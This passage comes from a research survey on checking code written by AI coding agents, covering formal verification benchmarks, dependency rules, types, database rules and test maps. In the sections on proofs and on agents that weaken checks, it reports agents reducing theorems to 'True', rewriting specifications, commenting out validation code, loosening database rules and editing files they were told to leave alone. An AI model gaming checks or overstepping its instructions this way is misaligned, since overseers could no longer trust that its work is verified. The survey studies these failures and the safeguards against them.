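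Mitchell and Shaaban's prototype does much less than their proposal. It works with Claude Code on TypeScript programs and looks for four patterns, mostly places where code might fail to handle every possible value. In a toy online shop, the agent had added "shipped" and "cancelled" as order statuses, but one function ignored cancelled orders and another had no label for shipped ones. The prototype made the compiler report both omissions, and both were fixed. Mitchell and Shaaban call the results promising but give no success rates. The same check wouldn't have stopped the blog's search page from showing drafts, because the search code never read a post's status.

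### From generated Java to a checked model

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a complete loop, called FORGE, for software that controls safety-critical machines. The agent writes ordinary Java, a language that models have seen far more of than Dafny or Lean, and other programs translate the Java into forms that checkers can handle. FORGE has seven phases:

1. The developers turn a description of the machine into a numbered list of requirements.
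2. Claude Code writes the Java in five steps, from overall structure to details, and records which requirement each part implements. Automatic checks confirm that the code compiles, covers every requirement and uses only permitted features of Java.
3. A program parses the Java into a structured model of the code.
4. Another program extracts a state machine, which consists of the controller's modes and the events that move it between them.
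5. Templates produce a formal description for each of three checkers.
6. Dafny checks the contract for each transition, FDR4 looks for deadlocks and endless internal loops, and Isabelle proves invariants and that no mode leaves the controller stuck. An audit then flags any specification that is trivially true.
7. FORGE turns each failure into a correction that points to the relevant Java, and the agent tries again.

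The case studies were a small ground robot with 23 requirements, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle with 51, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks with 81. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 full runs passed every check within two or three attempts, while none of 30 single attempts did. In another 15 runs, the agent saw compilation and translation errors but not the checkers' results, and every final program failed at least one checker.

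The agent therefore needed the checkers' feedback to pass their checks, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the feedback made the machines safer. All ten single attempts at the chemical detector failed because the Java didn't compile. All ten for the ground robot compiled but contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the later stages, a fault unrelated to how the robot moves. Isabelle also rejected a final mode in which the chemical detector did nothing, which Wei and colleagues describe as harmless in the Java program. The program passed after the agent added an idle step.

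The translation also requires the agent to avoid several common features of Java, which would exclude much ordinary web code. Nobody has proved that the extracted state machine behaves like the Java, and Wei and colleagues say an engineer should review the evidence before trusting it. The Dafny contracts come from the generated code, and the coverage check detects missing requirements but not wrongly implemented ones, so a robot that consistently turned towards obstacles might pass.

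### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to vibe coding. They tested models on 12,504 specifications and found success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problem sets differed between languages, so the rates can't be used to rank them. They reported that success on an older Dafny test, in which models restore missing proof hints, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts problems solved by any of the models tested, and the best single model reached about 89%.

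*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) is a harder test, with 1,006 competition problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the problem description 97.5% of the time, but when given a correct specification and program, it produced an acceptable Verus proof only 13.8% of the time.

By October, this had changed. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 problems then available into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Opus 5.5 was newer than GPT-5.5 and could use the checker's errors to revise its proofs, whereas GPT-5.5 had only one attempt. Of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The published Verus proofs may have helped it there, but it could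 not have memorized Lean proofs of these theorems because none existed.

Small models improved too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort.

Whole projects are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the interfaces and specifications of 43 projects and 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The study dates from August and doesn't include the newest models.

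| Test | Language | Given to the model | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Specification | – | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Specification | – | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Specification | – | 27% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | Plain description | 1 | 6.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | Specification and code | 1 | 13.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Verus, 50 longest proofs | Specification and code | Up to 10 | 98% |
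| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean | Specification and code | Up to 40 | 100% |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean, whole projects | Specifications | 90 minutes | 63% |

In the row closest to vibe coding (6.8%), the model had to write the specification, the code and the proof from a plain description. GPT-5.5 got the specification right in 57.2% of problems when that was its only task. Current models would probably do much better, but the near-perfect results come from tests where people had already written the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues, who sell verification, say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' programs, whose specifications they have to write from scratch.

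### The largest verified programs

*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) observed, referring to Carlini's experiment, that AI could write a C compiler but not yet prove it correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert directing many agents had moved the core of CompCert to Lean in about six weeks. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave as their source code requires. The part they moved was 149,038 lines of Rocq, another proof language. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction. As with Bun, the agents had a finished design to copy, and here they also had a proof, so the task was easier than verifying Carlini's compiler would be.

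In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) and their agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days without starting from an existing proof. Their main theorem covers the kernel and several programs running on it. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed much of its structure themselves.

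A smaller example, the compression library lean-zip, shows the limits of a proof's protection. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI translated the library from C and proved it correct. The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data below about a gigabyte returns the original. *log who watches the watchers* reports that an agent ran the library more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also found a way to make the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified, stop working.

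### Proofs of the wrong thing

A checker can accept a program without proving anything useful about it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, repeated an earlier method for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model copied its form. For programs without a postcondition, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but not that they gave the right answers. The evidence that most did came from ordinary tests, which 92.6% of all the programs passed.

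A weak postcondition is harder to notice than a missing one. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result to be zero or more. A function that always returns zero satisfies that specification. Their own system required every accepted proof to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the fully verified programs in one benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

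Experts miss such gaps too. Xie and colleagues tested their reviewed specifications on deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that accepted some of them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its specification allowed the answer −9 and −8. The same kind of test would expose the weak contract for *Rename*, which accepts a result where every other user is missing.

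In large projects, agents can make a theorem meaningless without causing any errors. The first audit of CompCert4Lean found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the project had still built successfully. In the xv6 project, a theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it guaranteed nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

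### Timing, outside services and interfaces

The proof for *Rename* also assumes that nothing else changes the names while the method runs. If the blog handles two requests at once, Ana and Ben could each find that "sam" is free before either takes it, and both end up with it. To rule this out, a proof must cover every possible order of the steps. The xv6 proof does this, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were poor at working out which part of a program should control which data at each moment.

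Verified code can still be too slow if its specification doesn't limit running time. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. After translation into Python, only six passed the original tests. The others ran out of time or memory, which their specifications hadn't limited. Even the xv6 theorem only restricts which outputs are allowed, and doesn't guarantee that the computer will produce one.

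A proof has to rely on assumptions about outside services. It could show that the blog sends one request to an email company for each new comment, but not that the email arrives. If the company changes how its service works, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the real blog. Similarly, proving that the blog's own code never deletes another person's comment doesn't protect comments if the online database accepts commands from anyone, as it did in some of the Lovable applications.

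Some user interface requirements are precise, such as a rule that authors see a delete button beside their own comments. A requirement that the button be easy to find is too imprecise for this, and trying the page is a better way to check it than proving it.

### Smaller proofs through module boundaries

When a checker examines code that calls *Rename*, it uses only *Rename*'s contract. An agent can therefore rewrite *Rename* and prove just that method again, as long as the contract stays the same. Boundaries also limit how much code can break an invariant. If only the users module can change names, the checker can prove that names stay unique by examining that module alone, which is why the User concept in Meng and Jackson's design can guarantee unique names by itself. Every function elsewhere in the blog that could write to the users table would need its own proof.

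Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave each kernel function separate files for its code, its specification, its proof and its links to other functions. Earlier, when the specification and proof shared a file, agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier, even to the point of making the specification meaningless. Separate files also let many agents work at once. Wang and colleagues divided CompCert into 166 units with stable interfaces for the same reason.

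Agents didn't find good boundaries by themselves, however. When they began verifying the xv6 file system, they described everything in terms of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to finish. They succeeded only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories first.

Some properties also remain hard to prove however well people divide the program. In the projects that Ye and colleagues tested, the unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. Specifications that needed no supporting theorems passed 83.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for those that needed a chain of at least four supporting theorems. Whether a specification involved another module made little difference.

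Once a proof exists, it can guard against regressions. GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours changing CompCert4Lean to produce faster programs, and the correctness theorem still held for the version that Wang and colleagues selected. On a set of small tests, programs compiled with that version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled with the original CompCert. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

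Changing the specifications was the slowest part of the xv6 project, because strengthening a guarantee in one place often meant revising many other files. A compiler's specification rarely changes, but the blog's changes with almost every request from its owner.

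## Dependency rules, types and tests that block faulty changes

Few changes to the blog will ever come with a proof, but checks that take less work can stop some of the faulty ones. Suppose the owner wants the comment code kept separate from the posts code. The owner can write this rule in an instruction file, which the harness adds to the model's context, but the model may not follow it. Alternatively, an ordinary program can examine every change and reject any that breaks the rule, whatever the model's context contains.

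Four kinds of check work like this. Each catches some faults and misses others:

| Check | What it examines | What it rejects | A fault that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency rules | Which files each file imports | Comment code that imports the posts module | Comment code that reads the posts table with its own database query |
| Types | What kind of value each piece of code expects | A post's identifier where a user's belongs | The latest ten posts where all of them belong |
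| Closed database access | Each request to the database | Any read or write that no rule allows | A write that an overly generous rule allows |
| Tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | A change that stops people logging in | Drafts in search results, if no test looks for them |

### Advice in instruction files

Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It ran four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones. The new tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file.

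Files the agents generated for themselves slightly lowered the average success rate on both sets, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Neither effect was statistically significant. The generated files also increased costs by at least 20%.

The agents responded to the files. When a file mentioned uv, a packaging tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. The unhelpful part was the project overview that most files contain, since agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with an overview as without one. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

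*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned the instruction files for coding agents in 12 Python projects into 788 automatic checks, then had GPT-5.2 attempt 300 tasks. When the agent had the instructions only as text, 67.0% of its final patches broke no rule. That share rose to 88.3% when the checks reported violations and the agent had up to five rounds to correct them, and none of the remaining violations involved architecture or forbidden commands. The share of tasks solved also rose, from 53.0% to 57.3%. When a second model criticized each patch in place of the checks, 50.3% of the patches broke no rule.

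Some of the gain in compliance comes from the study's design, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and determined the final score. The checks also produce false positives. When people reviewed a sample of the violations flagged in the projects' existing code, only 83% were real.

### Rules on which module may import which

In most programming languages, a file has to name the other files it uses in import statements, and a program can collect these without running the code. Let E be the set of pairs (a, b) where module a imports module b, and let A be the set of pairs the rules allow. The check accepts a change only if

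E ⊆ A

In a blog application, a dependency rule might let the page-building code import the posts, comments and users modules, but forbid those modules to import one another. Suppose the owner wants each comment to show the title of its post, and a coding agent imports the posts module into the comments module. The automated check fails and names the offending file. The agent then has to combine posts and comments in the page-building code, where later agents will expect to find such connections.

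The check can't detect coupling that doesn't involve an import. For example, E stays the same if the comment code queries the posts table directly. Meng and Jackson also forbid concepts from reading one another's data, but a list of imports isn't enough to enforce that. The earlier regression in which closing an account left old posts online would also pass, because the agent changed the inside of a function that other code was already allowed to use.

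Import checkers can also miss violations. For *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) wrote a checker to test 184 dependency rules from instruction files in open-source projects. They reviewed 40 rules that the code appeared to follow and found that the checker had missed violations of five.

### OpenAI's product with fixed layers

OpenAI built a large product around rules of this kind. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team there started from an empty repository in late August 2025 and let the company's agent, Codex, write everything, including the tests and documentation. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the agents through roughly 1,500 pull requests, which people could review but didn't have to.

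The team divided each area of the product, such as its settings, into six layers: types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI. Dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. Functions that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom code checks and structural tests, which Codex also wrote, reject any other dependency. Further checks limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Because the team controls the wording of the error messages, each one also includes instructions for the agent to fix the problem.

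Lopopolo says the team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. When documentation isn't enough, the team now turns the written rule into a check.

OpenAI, which sells Codex, estimates that the work took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. Nobody built the same product by hand, or with agents but without the layers, for comparison. Even if the estimate is right, it is unclear how much of the saving came from the layers, because the team also gave its agents a browser, logs and automated reviewers. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, notes that language models help to monitor the architecture alongside the fixed checks.

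The rules didn't stop Codex from copying poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Agents now regularly look for such patterns and propose repairs. The team is less strict about tests than about layers. Few checks can block a change, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the work. Lopopolo argues that this makes sense when corrections take little effort, and says the team doesn't yet know how well the architecture will hold up over years.

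### How often agents break architectural rules

Ghimire and Damian also looked at 7,480 commits to code covered by a dependency rule, 1,728 of which had traces of agents. Five of these 1,728 commits (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with nine (0.16%) of the others. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and they estimate that settling the question would take about seven times as many commits.

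*Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) reports a small experiment in which the prompt told models to keep an application's core logic separate from its database, then asked for a speed improvement that encouraged connecting the two. GPT-5.1 kept the two separate in all five runs. Claude 4.5 broke the rule in one of five runs, and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, broke it in four of five.

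*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of them. In the six months after adoption, the code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, but the number of structural problems, such as modules that depend on each other in a circle, hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). This is evidence against rapid architectural decay, at least in established projects whose maintainers may review what the agents write.

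When agents work alone, requiring a particular structure can make their programs less correct. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the server side of Conduit, the application on which the blog is based, from a complete specification. The easiest version of the task specified only the web framework. The hardest also required four layers, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. For the eight agent-model pairings that did reasonably well on the easiest version, the share of test assertions passed was on average 30 percentage points lower on the hardest.

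The layers were only partly responsible. Of the three models that also attempted a version with the layers as the only added requirement, MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better than before, but Kimi-K2.5 fell from 85% to 71% and GPT-5.2 from 78% to 49%. Faults in how the code handled data were the leading cause of failures overall. These models are no longer the strongest available. The program that verified the structure ran only after the agent had finished, so the agent never saw the errors it reported. Sharma's agent did see such errors, and solved more tasks as a result.

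### Types

A type specifies what kind of value a piece of code accepts or returns, such as a number, a date or a list of posts. The compiler, or a separate type checker, compares types throughout the program and rejects any mismatch before the program runs. Meng and Jackson's design did not prevent code from passing a post's identifier where a user's belongs. Type checking can catch this mistake, but only if the two identifiers have separate types. If both are just other names for text, TypeScript treats them as interchangeable.

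How many faults types catch depends on how the agent uses them. If the blog's owner asks for a drafts feature, the agent could define drafts and published posts as separate types and make the search page accept only published posts. Code that passed everything in the posts table to the search page would then fail to compile until someone filtered out the drafts. If the agent instead marks drafts with a true-or-false field on the existing type, the old search code still compiles and shows drafts to everyone.

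Types also can't guarantee the form of data that comes from outside the program. A browser can send text where the code expects a number, so OpenAI's team requires Codex to check the form of all incoming data where it enters the program.

Type-constrained generation applies the same rules while the model is still writing. Before each token, a checker works out which tokens could lead to a correctly typed program. The software sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

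p′_i = p_i / Σ_{j∈V} p_j for every token i in V

where V is the set of valid tokens. If *author* is a user with a name and an email address, the model can continue "author." with "name" but not with "title". *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that this more than halved compilation errors in TypeScript across a range of models, and consistently produced more programs that worked correctly.

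The benefit for vibe coding is probably smaller. The technique requires control over how the software chooses tokens, which users of commercial agents don't normally have. A coding agent can also run the compiler and fix the errors it reports. Most of the remaining faults are ones neither method would detect, such as a discount with the right type but the wrong percentage.

### Databases that refuse by default

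The blog's data passes through the database whatever code the agent writes, so a rule there applies to every page and every future version of the code. The exposed Lovable applications lacked adequate rules of this kind. Under a closed default, the database refuses every request until a rule allows it. The main advantage is that a forgotten rule produces an empty page, which the owner will notice, whereas under an open default the page works and strangers can read the data.

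A closed default doesn't protect against a bad rule. An agent fixing the empty page may write a rule that lets anyone read everything. In some of the applications that Deng and colleagues audited, agents had similarly weakened protections to get rid of errors.

Databases can also enforce rules about data. If the agent declares that usernames in the users table must be unique, the database will reject a second "sam" even when two people request the name at the same moment. The method the checker accepted in the last section could not guarantee this.

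In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested what happens when such rules aren't in the database. Their six rules included that no two people in a university's records share an email address and that no instructor advises more than five students. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each wrote five database commands per rule that could break it. When neither the prompt nor the database mentioned the rules, none of the 60 commands included any check.

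When the prompt listed all six rules, 55 of the 60 responses included a check, four had none and one was empty. But if a change would break a rule, 40 of the 55 did nothing and reported no error. Many of the rest could fail if two people made changes at once, and only one response used PostgreSQL's general protection against this.

The researchers read the commands but didn't run them, and they argue for doing more in the database, so they had a reason to look for failures outside it. They also chose several rules that span more than one table, which most databases can't enforce directly, and built a prototype that can. The blog's username rule doesn't need such a prototype because it involves only one column of one table.

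### A map from code to tests

A test suite can also block faulty changes if a server runs it on every proposed change and rejects any change that fails a test. Pan and colleagues' results support rerunning earlier tests, since agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code once their own code passed those tests. For an application as small as the blog, the server can run every test. A large project's suite may take too long to run after each edit, and an agent that runs only the tests near its change can miss a regression elsewhere.

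Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, present a tool that tells the agent which tests to run. It works in four steps:

1. The tool reads a Python project and records which functions call one another, which files import one another, and which tests seem to exercise which code. It works out the last of these partly from names, so that "test_posts.py" goes with "posts.py".
2. For each source file, it lists the tests that a change might affect and gives them scores.
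3. It saves the result as a text file. After editing the code, the agent searches this file for the tests related to its change.
4. The agent runs those tests and repairs whatever it has broken.

The score depends on the kind of link between the test and the code, w, and on how reliable the link is, c:

score = 0.7w + 0.3c

A test scores 0.965 if it calls the changed function directly (w = 0.95, c = 1) and 0.658 if it reaches it through other functions (w = 0.70, c = 0.56). Suppose the blog's agent adds the limit of ten posts to the function that fetches a user's posts. The map would list the tests for the profile page and for closing an account, although the owner never mentioned closing accounts in the request. But the account test would fail only if its made-up user had more than ten posts.

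Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model compressed to run on consumer hardware. They compared the agent's performance with no extra instructions, with instructions to develop test-first (write a failing test, then the code that makes it pass), and with both the test-first instructions and the map.

| | No extra instructions | Test-first | Test-first with map |
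|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Earlier tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke any earlier test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

With the map, the agent broke far fewer tests, but about as many of its patches broke something. The difference comes from five tasks that the paper lists as having severe regressions, in most of which a single patch made every earlier test fail. Without those five, the three rates would be 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.7%. Excluding them is unfair to the map, because the other setups did badly on those tasks and avoiding such failures matters. But on four of the five, the agent with the map avoided the regression by producing no patch. Alonso and colleagues think it did so because the map indicated a high risk. They report no significance tests, and a handful of different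 outcomes could change the result.

Alonso and colleagues give two reasons why test-first instructions alone might do harm. Long instructions take up context that a small model needs for the code, and they seem to encourage larger changes without showing which existing tests those changes put at risk. The map supplies that information. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that written specifications help mainly when they contain something the agent didn't know. But their earlier experiments on prompt length measured how many tasks the agent solved, not how many tests it broke. The explanation also relies on the map's instructions being only 20 lines long, and the paper is unclear about whether they had already been shortened from 107 lines when this experiment was run.

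A second trial used another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 25 tasks. The agent solved eight with the map and six without it. It broke no tests either way, so the trial provides no further evidence on whether the map reduces regressions. Nobody has yet shown whether the map helps a leading model with a much larger context.

TDAD also lets the agent skip the listed tests or submit a patch that fails them. To block faulty patches, the server would have to run the tests itself.

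### Agents that weaken the checks

An agent that can edit the whole project can also get past a check by changing the check itself. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that removed a type error by commenting out the validation code. Another agent was told not to modify existing code, but it changed core configuration files and left the system unable to start. Even with no check to get past, agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks, and tests of the finished task didn't reveal these changes.

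Keeping the checks where the agent can't change them is part of the solution. The server can run its own copy of the old tests and ignore the agent's version. Alonso and colleagues took a similar precaution when they let an agent improve TDAD itself over 15 rounds. They made the script that scored each round read-only and recorded its checksum, a short code calculated from the script's contents that would reveal any edit.

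Locking the tests doesn't stop an agent from writing code that works only for those tests. If a test checks that Ben can't delete Ana's comment, code that refuses requests from anyone called Ben will pass. Tests that the agent can't see, or that use new names on each run, make this much harder.

Some old tests do have to change. If the owner decides that administrators may delete abusive comments, a test requiring that only authors can delete comments is now wrong. The server can't distinguish a legitimate update from tampering, so someone has to approve the change. The owner can't judge test code, but could answer a question such as "Until now only authors could delete comments. Should administrators be able to as well?"

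### Behaviour that no test covers

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched code reviews from six projects for design requirements that the tests didn't check, such as how to handle errors. They matched 1,787 of these with 495 tasks. The best agent satisfied all the applicable requirements on only 50.2% of its tasks, and whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it met the requirements.

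A developer fixed duplicate results in the web framework Django with a method that passed every test, but other developers later removed it because it failed with PostgreSQL. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro attempted the same task, chose the same method and also passed the tests.

Telling the agents about the relevant requirements lowered the share of patches with a violation by at most 6.35 percentage points, and the share stayed above 30%. The exact rates are uncertain because language models judged the violations, and they agreed with human experts on about 81% of a sample. Tests could check some of the requirements, for instance by running the Django suite on PostgreSQL as well, but not those that depend on judgement, such as choosing between speed and simplicity.

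### Rules that block a redesign

A strict rule can also reject a good change. Sharma's tool deliberately interprets unclear instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. On six tasks from the pylint project, the agent solved three without the checks and none with them. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the failures, and the agent did better with the checks overall.

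Enforcing a rule is hardest when existing code already breaks it. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that 33 of their 184 rules (18%) were broken on the day someone wrote them, usually by older code. One rule barred agents from using a library in business code, which already used it in 107 places. Such rules often describe the design a team is moving towards. A check that enforced this rule literally would reject every change, including those that removed some of the 107 uses.

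Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A check could then allow the 107 existing uses, reject a 108th, and drop each exception from its list once an agent removes that use. If a redesign needs a dependency that the rules forbid, the team can change the rule first, in a separate step, so that it adds the dependency deliberately.

This works for a team that understands its own architecture. But the blog's owner would have to rely on the agent to explain why a rule should change, and the agent has a reason to ask for a change whenever a rule blocks its patch.

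## Effects of code structure and stronger models on agent reliability

The case for concepts, layers and dependency rules assumes that coding agents, like people, do better work in well-structured code. To test this, researchers have to give the same agent the same task in two versions of a program that behave alike but differ in structure. SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench compared agent-written and human-written versions that often differed in behaviour too, so they didn't meet this condition.

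### The same tasks in clean and messy code

Such pairs of programs rarely exist, so Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. For three, an agent made a clean project messier by copying logic, adding unused code and merging small functions into the larger ones that called them. For the other three, an agent cleaned up a messy project. Both versions of a project had to pass the same tests, apart from small adjustments. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version. The task descriptions named no files, so the agent had to find the right code itself.

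The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests in the cleaner code (91.3%) as in the messier code (92.1%). But in the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign of uncertainty about an earlier edit.

Most of the saving came from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. On tasks centred on one dense piece of code, it read 1.8% more, because the clean-up spread the same logic over more functions. In one project, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and one task there took 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the clean-up added helpers around a complicated function but left the function itself unchanged, and the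 task took 8% more tokens.

Results varied widely around these averages. Eleven of the 27 tasks that involved differing code took more tokens in the cleaner version, and the highest token count among ten identical runs was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Comments could also have distorted the comparison, since some cleaner versions had thousands more lines of them. When Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs, clean code's advantage grew in the two pairs that had large gaps in comments.

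Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code checker they used to define cleanliness, so they had no commercial reason to find that cleanliness made no difference to the agent's success. But the agent scored above 90% on both versions of the code, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent broke the project's existing tests, so the experiment provides no evidence about regressions. Because both versions had the same overall architecture, the experiment tested tidiness more than modularity.

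### Code-health scores

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect on correctness, but mainly in weaker models. The researchers, several of them employees of the company CodeScene, used its CodeHealth metric, which scores code from 1 to 10 based on warning signs such as deep nesting and overlong functions. They took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them healthy (a score of at least 9). They asked models to refactor each solution, improving its organization without changing what it does, and then ran its tests.

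| Model | Healthy code broken | Unhealthy code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, but those tests used only 1,000 files and could easily have missed a modest effect. Claude Code's low rates partly reflect how little it attempted. In more than 60% of the files it didn't break, the CodeHealth score stayed the same, and its edits were mostly renaming and reformatting.

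The healthy and unhealthy files were also solutions to different problems. A hard problem can lead a contestant to write tangled code and also make that code risky to change, so the tangling may not have caused the failures. Together, a file's CodeHealth, length and predictability to the model forecast breakage only slightly better than chance.

### Earlier doubts about modular code

Before coding agents were common, researchers questioned whether modular code helps models. In *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) put two example programs in a prompt and asked the model to solve a new problem. An earlier study had found that modular examples helped, but a language model had rewritten those examples and might have improved them in other ways. Kang and colleagues therefore had people merge the functions in the rewritten examples back together,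 so that the modular and merged versions differed only in modularity.

GPT-4o-mini solved 14.3% of problems from one contest collection after seeing modular examples and 14.4% after seeing merged ones. DeepSeekCoder 33B did slightly better with modular examples (9.4% against 8.8%), and Code Llama 7B did worse (2.6% against 4.4%). These models are old. They also only imitated the examples and never had to change them, which is the task modularity is supposed to help with.

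More recently, *Doc2Harness* (2026) examined 57 harnesses for coding agents, three written by each of 19 models. Among harnesses of similar length, those with more modules tended to pass fewer tests (a partial correlation of −0.42). This is weak evidence against modularity because the study counted every Python file as a module, so a harness split into many files at arbitrary points would count as highly modular. None of these experiments gives an agent the same large program both undivided and split into independent modules, which is the comparison most needed to evaluate Meng and Jackson's design.

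### The argument that better models will cope

The opposing view is that structure will matter less with each new model, because a strong enough model can work with poor code and reorganize or rewrite it when it becomes a problem. Paying for careful structure now would then compensate for a weakness that will soon disappear. The small gap for Sonnet 4.5 fits this view, as does SWE-CI's finding that newer models did better than older ones from the same provider.

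For this to work in a blog whose owner doesn't read code, the agent has to restructure code well when asked, choose a good structure without being asked, and preserve the program's behaviour while doing either. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Restructuring on request

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) provides evidence that models can restructure a program. It tests whether a model can rescue a failing system, in this case Proof, an online editor in which several people can work on a document at once. Users created more than 4,000 documents after Proof launched, but repeated crashes left them unable to open important work. Several parts of the program, including database records, repair routines and the live editor, could each change what counted as the current document.

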